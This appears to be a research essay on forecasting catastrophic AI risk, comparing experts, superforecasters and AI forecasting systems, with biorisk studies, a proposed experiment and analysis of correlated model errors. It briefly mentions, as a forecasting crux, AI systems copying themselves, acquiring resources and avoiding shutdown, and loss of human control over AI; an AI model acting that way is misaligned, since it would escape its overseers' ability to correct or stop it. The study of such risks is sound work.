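| They expected different events by 2030 | This explained little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for it |
| They had different views of the world in general | Their disagreements often led back to this |

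Both sides spent many hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, which is evidence that they understood each other. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics left out a point when they summarised the worried side's position. The worried side had put that point first in its own description: avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics may have understood each separate argument without seeing which one mattered most to their opponents.

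The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes about near-term events and also considered some from McCaslin and colleagues' interviews. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and several more years without one would reassure the worried side. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

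Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100, but the worried side's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two sides came much closer on a broader question: whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half of humanity, or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The worried side gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics' risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. So the broader definition, the longer period, or both must account for much of the apparent agreement.

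The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for a million years. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%. This reduces the ratio between them from about 170 to 32, which is still a huge disagreement.

Many of these differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried side started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that the worried side has to rely on such arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened. Another replied that long arguments about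 the future are usually wrong, and that supporters of such an argument should take it as a strong warning when the argument fails to move people with good forecasting records.

That point would be stronger if the records covered long-run questions. The institute also chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can show what kept two opposed groups apart, but not how far typical experts differ from typical generalists. A low estimate didn't always mean little concern. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

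### Biological risks from AI

Experts and generalists have agreed much more closely about biological risks from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalists estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar estimates.

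Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An organiser who used only the groups' baseline estimate of 0.3% would have missed that the condition for their higher estimate of 1.5% had already been met. Because the institute had asked for both estimates, readers could switch to the higher one without a new survey.

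The participants also estimated how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI models were also better protected and screening of synthetic DNA orders were mandatory. Estimates like these are more useful to a government than one overall probability because they show what a particular policy might achieve.

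A later study could check some forecasts against a real result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models from mid-2025.

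| Share of novices who finished all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, even though the virologists knew laboratory work best. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. But the samples were small. When Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters' predictions of the AI group's success rate with those of all the experts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found about 24% of the time.

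Superforecasters tend to expect less from AI than experts do. Their lower expectations helped them here but hurt them on the questions about AI progress that Todd checked. A fair comparison of the two groups therefore needs both questions on which AI turns out less useful than people expected and questions on which it turns out more useful.

Individual estimates also varied widely even though the groups' medians agreed, so an organiser can predict little about a person's estimate from whether they are an expert. Before the 77 participants learned the trial's result, the middle half of their estimates for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, a far larger ratio than the one between the tournament experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

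Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again. Their median for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates of the risk given possible future trial results moved much closer together. This is one of the few cases where new evidence seems to have narrowed a disagreement about AI risk. But the researchers had shown participants one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the narrowing may come from the pull toward the median that Delphi studies also find. A better test would show half of the participants only the trial result.

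### Smaller disasters

In May and June 2026, the LEAP forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. So superforecasters don't consider every AI danger unlikely. Experts and superforecasters most often pictured cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

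The same survey asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's summary of the survey gives medians for this question only for experts, so we can't tell from the two groups' close agreement about smaller events whether they have also converged on catastrophe.

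The experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI had improved faster than most experts expected. Experts may have become more confident in society's defences. It seems at least as likely that the estimate fell because different kinds of experts were answering, since LEAP recruited many economists, policy specialists and people from industry. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

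### When the two groups agree

The table puts the results side by side, which makes it easier to test explanations for when experts and generalists agree. For the 2023 collaboration, it compares the worried group with the sceptics.

| Question | Experts or worried side | Superforecasters or sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (2026) | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
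| Very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years (2023) | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 (2022) | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (2022) | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 (2023) | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 (2022) | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
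| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (2023) | 20% | 0.12% | 170 |

Experts and superforecasters don't reliably agree more when the deadline is nearer. The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. The gap in percentage points was smaller for 2030, but only because both estimates were tiny. In the collaboration, the two sides were closest on the question about the next thousand years.

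Shared base rates are a better explanation. Industrial accidents, cyberattacks and epidemics have happened many times, so both groups can start from similar records. No such record exists for human extinction, whether by AI or by nuclear war, and the ratio between the groups' estimates is nearly the same for both. The explanation also fits the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, where the running totals were close for a trillion dollars of damage and far apart for permanent disempowerment.

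Concrete mechanisms may also help experts and forecasters agree. The biological risk study tied its estimates to specific abilities, such as solving laboratory problems, and to specific safeguards. But in McCaslin and colleagues' study, experts and superforecasters drew very different conclusions from the same clearly defined warning signs. To agree, people seem to need a shared idea of what usually follows an event as well as a clear description of it.

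None of these explanations can be separated from the choice of participants. The collaboration recruited people who disagreed, the tournament attracted many experts from one movement, and the biological studies recruited mostly from laboratories and biosecurity groups. The studies also asked their questions in different years. To find out what causes agreement, a researcher would have to ask the same people about harms of several sizes, with and without precedents, and with different deadlines.

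### An experiment that would test the separated design

None of these studies randomly assigned whether evidence gathering and probability judgment were done by separate people. In the tournament, the collaboration and the surveys, everyone who gave evidence or reasons could also give probabilities. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report all read it. We therefore can't tell whether separating the two jobs improves estimates, or whether any benefit would come from better reading material, better judges or more time.

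A two-by-two experiment could answer this for near-term questions. The organiser would recruit AI experts and generalists, and randomly choose some of the experts to write a dossier on each topic. The remaining experts would be assessors, along with the generalists. Half of the assessors in each group, chosen at random, would get the dossier. Everyone would then forecast the same AI questions, and the organiser would score them when the answers came in. Suppose the average Brier scores were as follows:

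| Assessors | Without the dossier | With the dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The separated design, in the bottom right cell, has the best score, but most of the benefit comes from the dossier. Compared with experts working without a dossier, the separated design improves the score by 0.04, while giving the experts the same dossier improves it by 0.03. A study that compared only generalists who had a dossier with experts who didn't could not have shown how much of the improvement came from the dossier. If the experts with a dossier had scored 0.15, the organiser should have kept them as assessors.

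Assessors without the dossier need the same pay and time as those with it, and should be free to do their own research. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure effort, which can differ between groups. The sceptics in the collaboration worked more than twice as long as their opponents, and LEAP's superforecasters took about twice as long over each survey as its experts. The people who write the dossier shouldn't know which questions the assessors will answer, or they could present a forecast as evidence.

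The questions should resolve within about a year, and the seed questions suggested earlier for AI risk would be a good start. The full set should include plenty of unlikely events and cover many topics, so that one surprise about the speed of AI progress doesn't decide the whole contest.

The experiment would have to be much larger than Parry and colleagues' study. If individuals' average scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.05, the organiser needs about 98 people per cell, or nearly 400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two cells. Detecting a difference of 0.01, like the one between the two groups with a dossier in the example, would take about 1,600 people in total. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so the organiser would probably have to recruit good forecasters who are not superforecasters.

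A cheaper version would give each assessor the dossier for a random half of the topics and compare that person's scores with and without it. This removes differences in skill between people from the measurement of the dossier's effect, but not from the comparison of experts with generalists, because the organiser can't assign expertise at random. The organiser could at least match the two groups on earlier forecasting scores to check whether knowledge of AI still helps among people who forecast equally well.

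The organiser could also ask everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after the experiment, without scoring the answers. If reading the dossiers raised the generalists' median from 0.4% to 2% and also improved their near-term forecasts, the organiser would know that their initial estimate was low partly because they lacked evidence. But the dossiers could still have improved their understanding of next year's AI models while misleading them about the end of the century.

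## Using AI forecasting systems to assign the probabilities

An experiment with nearly 400 human forecasters would be slow and expensive, as would any large panel that has to read a long dossier. AI forecasting systems, most of them language models with software that helps them search and compare sources, can do the same reading in minutes. Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled human forecaster a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

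The workshop on AI risk modelling considered using AI systems to simulate experts. Recent forecasting results suggest that AI systems could also take on the generalist's role of assigning probabilities.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

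Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they did not answer the same questions as the newest AI systems. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting, but randomised experiments from its own project support the point that working in teams improves forecasts.

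The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by giving professional forecasters and AI "bots" the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The top four individuals were all professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an organiser can't get good forecasts just by pooling every available system.

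These contests mostly test short-run forecasting. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, all resolved between January and May 2026.

### Forecasting with a market price in view

When forecasters on ForecastBench answer a market question, they see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price. The scores below are on an index where 100 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% gets 50.

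| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

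Forecasters have no useful market price for AI extinction to start from, because people who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they were right. The first row of the table is therefore the most worrying for an organiser who wants an AI assessor. It probably understates what the best systems can do, since the baseline models lacked the search tools that competing systems use. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done without the prices.

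### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute has already used AI models to estimate catastrophic risk. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, collects estimates from the four models that score highest on a general index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Outlook publishes the median of the four estimates, weighted equally.

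A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute published these estimates from 10 September:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

LEAP's human experts had given lower figures for a similar question about AI a few months earlier, such as 2% by 2050.

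The models' figures imply that the annual risk from AI will change a great deal over time. It is 0.01% in the first year, then averages about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030 and 0.28% a year until 2050, before falling back to about 0.14%. The 12-month figure alone does not show these changes.

For 2050, the individual estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The two middle estimates must therefore both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a second model that agreed with Opus 5 would have lowered the median to between 3% and 3.75%. The choice of models can thus change the result by about a factor of two, much as the choice of experts does in a survey.

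In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model both gathers evidence and judges the probabilities. It chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. Readers can check the listed sources but can't see what the model missed. The searches can also turn up other people's risk estimates, which an organiser preparing a dossier would leave out.

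The institute describes the system as a supplement to human estimates. Its advantages are that it runs every week and that the models can answer questions about many outcomes and dates, which would tire human forecasters.

### Simulated panels that read a supplied briefing

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to the separated design. The organiser supplies the evidence, and five copies of a language model use the Delphi method to make estimates from it. Each copy is instructed to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. Another copy writes the summary between rounds.

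Most numbers in a risk model have no known true value, so Lorenz and Fritz first used numbers that do. They took three published tests of how well AI agents can hack software, hid one agent's success rate, and had a panel estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. The table gives errors in percentage points for panels that used GPT-5.1. The correlations with the true values are for agents doing the same type of task.

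| Test | Panel's average error | Error from guessing the other agents' average | Correlation, names hidden | Correlation, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 12.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 20.0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 16.7 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

When Lorenz and Fritz counted all types of task together, the correlations for the two leading models were between 0.91 and 0.98. (The negative correlations are less strange than they look. Hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near that average will give its lowest estimates for the best agents.)

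The results are good, but most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while a description of the test hardly helped. The panels must have relied partly on what the models had learned about each agent in training. The experiment therefore shows that the models had learned a lot about AI agents, but it is weaker evidence that they can assess an unfamiliar dossier. The panels' ranges were also less reliable than their best guesses, and contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases.

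Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human expert studies with simulated panels. One study asked how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of different abilities. Its two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5 points. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' on most questions about probabilities, but less close on open-ended quantities, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack.

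They also differed more about the distant future. The simulated panels' medians for sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. By 2300, the two AI models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Estimates of AI catastrophe require even more extrapolation, because the ice-sheet panels had past melting to start from.

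A badly worded question is easier to fix with a simulated panel because rerunning it costs little, while few organisers could afford to bring a human panel back for one unclear sentence. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when victims do pay, but four of the five panellists in each simulated panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

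Giving the copies different roles had little effect on their estimates. In the ransomware study, copies of one model with different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after reading the summary. Different models with the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five "superforecasters", the panels' estimates changed by only 2 or 3 points on average. An organiser therefore can't separate experts from generalists by telling the same model to play both, and has to control what the model reads to separate evidence gathering from probability judgment.

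### Giving one assessor different dossiers

Measuring a dossier's effect on human assessors takes two groups or two sets of topics, because people remember what they have read, while an AI model can start afresh with each version of the dossier. For the ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz added observations published after the original panel had met, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28%.

An organiser could use the same method to test how opposing evidence on AI risk affects a model's estimate. Suppose a model gives 1% without a dossier, 4% with only the worried experts' evidence, and 0.5% with only the sceptics' evidence. The first dossier multiplies the odds by about 4.1, and the second halves them. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the model should give about 2% with both. An answer of 4% would suggest that the sceptics' evidence had no effect when combined with the other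 side's. The organiser could also change the order of the evidence, hide the authors' names or remove one study at a time.

Each version needs repeated runs because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question and repeated every query five times. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, single answers scored 0.54 and averages of five scored 0.85. If a model's answers typically vary by 2 percentage points, an organiser needs about 63 runs per dossier for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That many runs would be impractical with human assessors but easy with a model.

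The model's training data may already include much of what is in the dossier. If experts summarise famous papers from that data, the model's estimate may not change at all, and the organiser could wrongly conclude that the papers don't matter. The dossier should therefore include evidence that is unpublished or newer than the training data, and the organiser should turn off web search.

The most useful comparison for the separated design would be between a dossier experts wrote and one the model compiled through its own research. The organiser could have the same model forecast near-term questions with each. Better scores with the experts' dossier would be direct evidence that experts contribute something the model can't find for itself. If the scores were equal, the organiser might need experts mainly to check facts and supply unpublished results.

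### Conditional and distant forecasts

Estimating risk step by step requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance that people permanently lose control if an AI system has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were working on a new test and expected results within months.

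The Automated AI Risk Outlook already publishes conditional forecasts. The models' group estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the condition that AI ability in March 2027 reaches the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. Applying that factor to the overall estimate would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Even an accurate conditional forecast wouldn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a similar factor. For example, a race between countries might both speed up AI progress and make them careless about safety. Alexander describes how the institute is studying such causal questions with Freeciv, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This could show whether AI models can tell causes from coincidences, at least in a game.

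Nobody has a comparable test for catastrophes decades away. De Neufville argues that AI models can do without much of the judgment human forecasters rely on, because they have time to base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. This convincingly explains their success on elections and economic statistics, but it is also a reason to expect less of them on AI catastrophe, which has no historical rate. De Neufville adds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, although people make the same mistakes.

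### When models make the same mistakes

Taking the median of several forecasts works best when their errors are unrelated. AI models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to be wrong together. If the errors of *n* equally good models have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.25.

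We can't measure this correlation for extinction estimates, but the models' answers are suspiciously similar. Kauk's 241 models came from 33 developers, yet the middle 90% of their estimates ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The AI researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. The newer half of the models also agreed with each other more closely than the older half did. The newer models may be converging on the truth, but they may also just share more of their training data.

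A human panel can have the same problem if its members have all read the same books. But an organiser can recruit a sceptic, whereas telling an AI model to play one mostly changes how it writes. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using different base models and treating disagreement between them as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. Given that advice, the gap between Opus 5's 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% is worth reporting alongside the median of 6%.

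### Human estimates in the training data

An AI model may repeat other people's estimates instead of forming its own. The median answer among Kauk's models was 10%, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written and developers' training choices, and are unlikely to be independent judgments. If so, an organiser who averages an AI estimate with a survey of researchers may count the researchers' views twice.

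Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, although it raised the upper end of their ranges. The best estimates may have stayed about the same because the models started from a remembered number and then found reasons for it, or because their quick answers were already sound.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which is harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, much of it written by worried people. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether their answers change. Only a developer could do this, and removing every trace of such widely discussed estimates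 would be difficult.

### Judging their own technology

The company that trained an AI model may lose money if governments decide that AI risk is high, so training could push the model's risk estimates down, whether or not anyone intended it. Human experts at AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. An organiser can choose experts who work elsewhere, but every leading AI model comes from a developer with a stake in the result.

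There is little sign so far that models understate the risk. The median estimate among Kauk's models was twice the researchers' 5%. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster, rather than human misuse or careless organisations.

The Automated AI Risk Outlook supports the same conclusion. Subtracting its models' estimate of AI catastrophe for 2050 from their estimate for all causes leaves 2.5% for other catastrophes. LEAP's experts gave 4.2% for all causes and 2% for AI, which leaves 2.2%. The subtraction is rough because the figures are medians, but the models and the human experts seem to agree closely about the risk from other causes, while the models' estimate for AI is three times the experts'.

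That counts against a bias toward reassurance, but the models may still be biased, because what people have written about the danger may have taught them to exaggerate it. Kauk cites research showing that models can to some degree predict their own behaviour and which questions they will answer correctly, so their estimates might one day draw on knowledge that human assessors lack. The same research describes this self-knowledge as unreliable. An organiser could look for bias in either direction by giving AI and human assessors the same dossiers on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If the two groups differed only on AI, the models' estimates on that subject would need an explanation before anyone relied on them.
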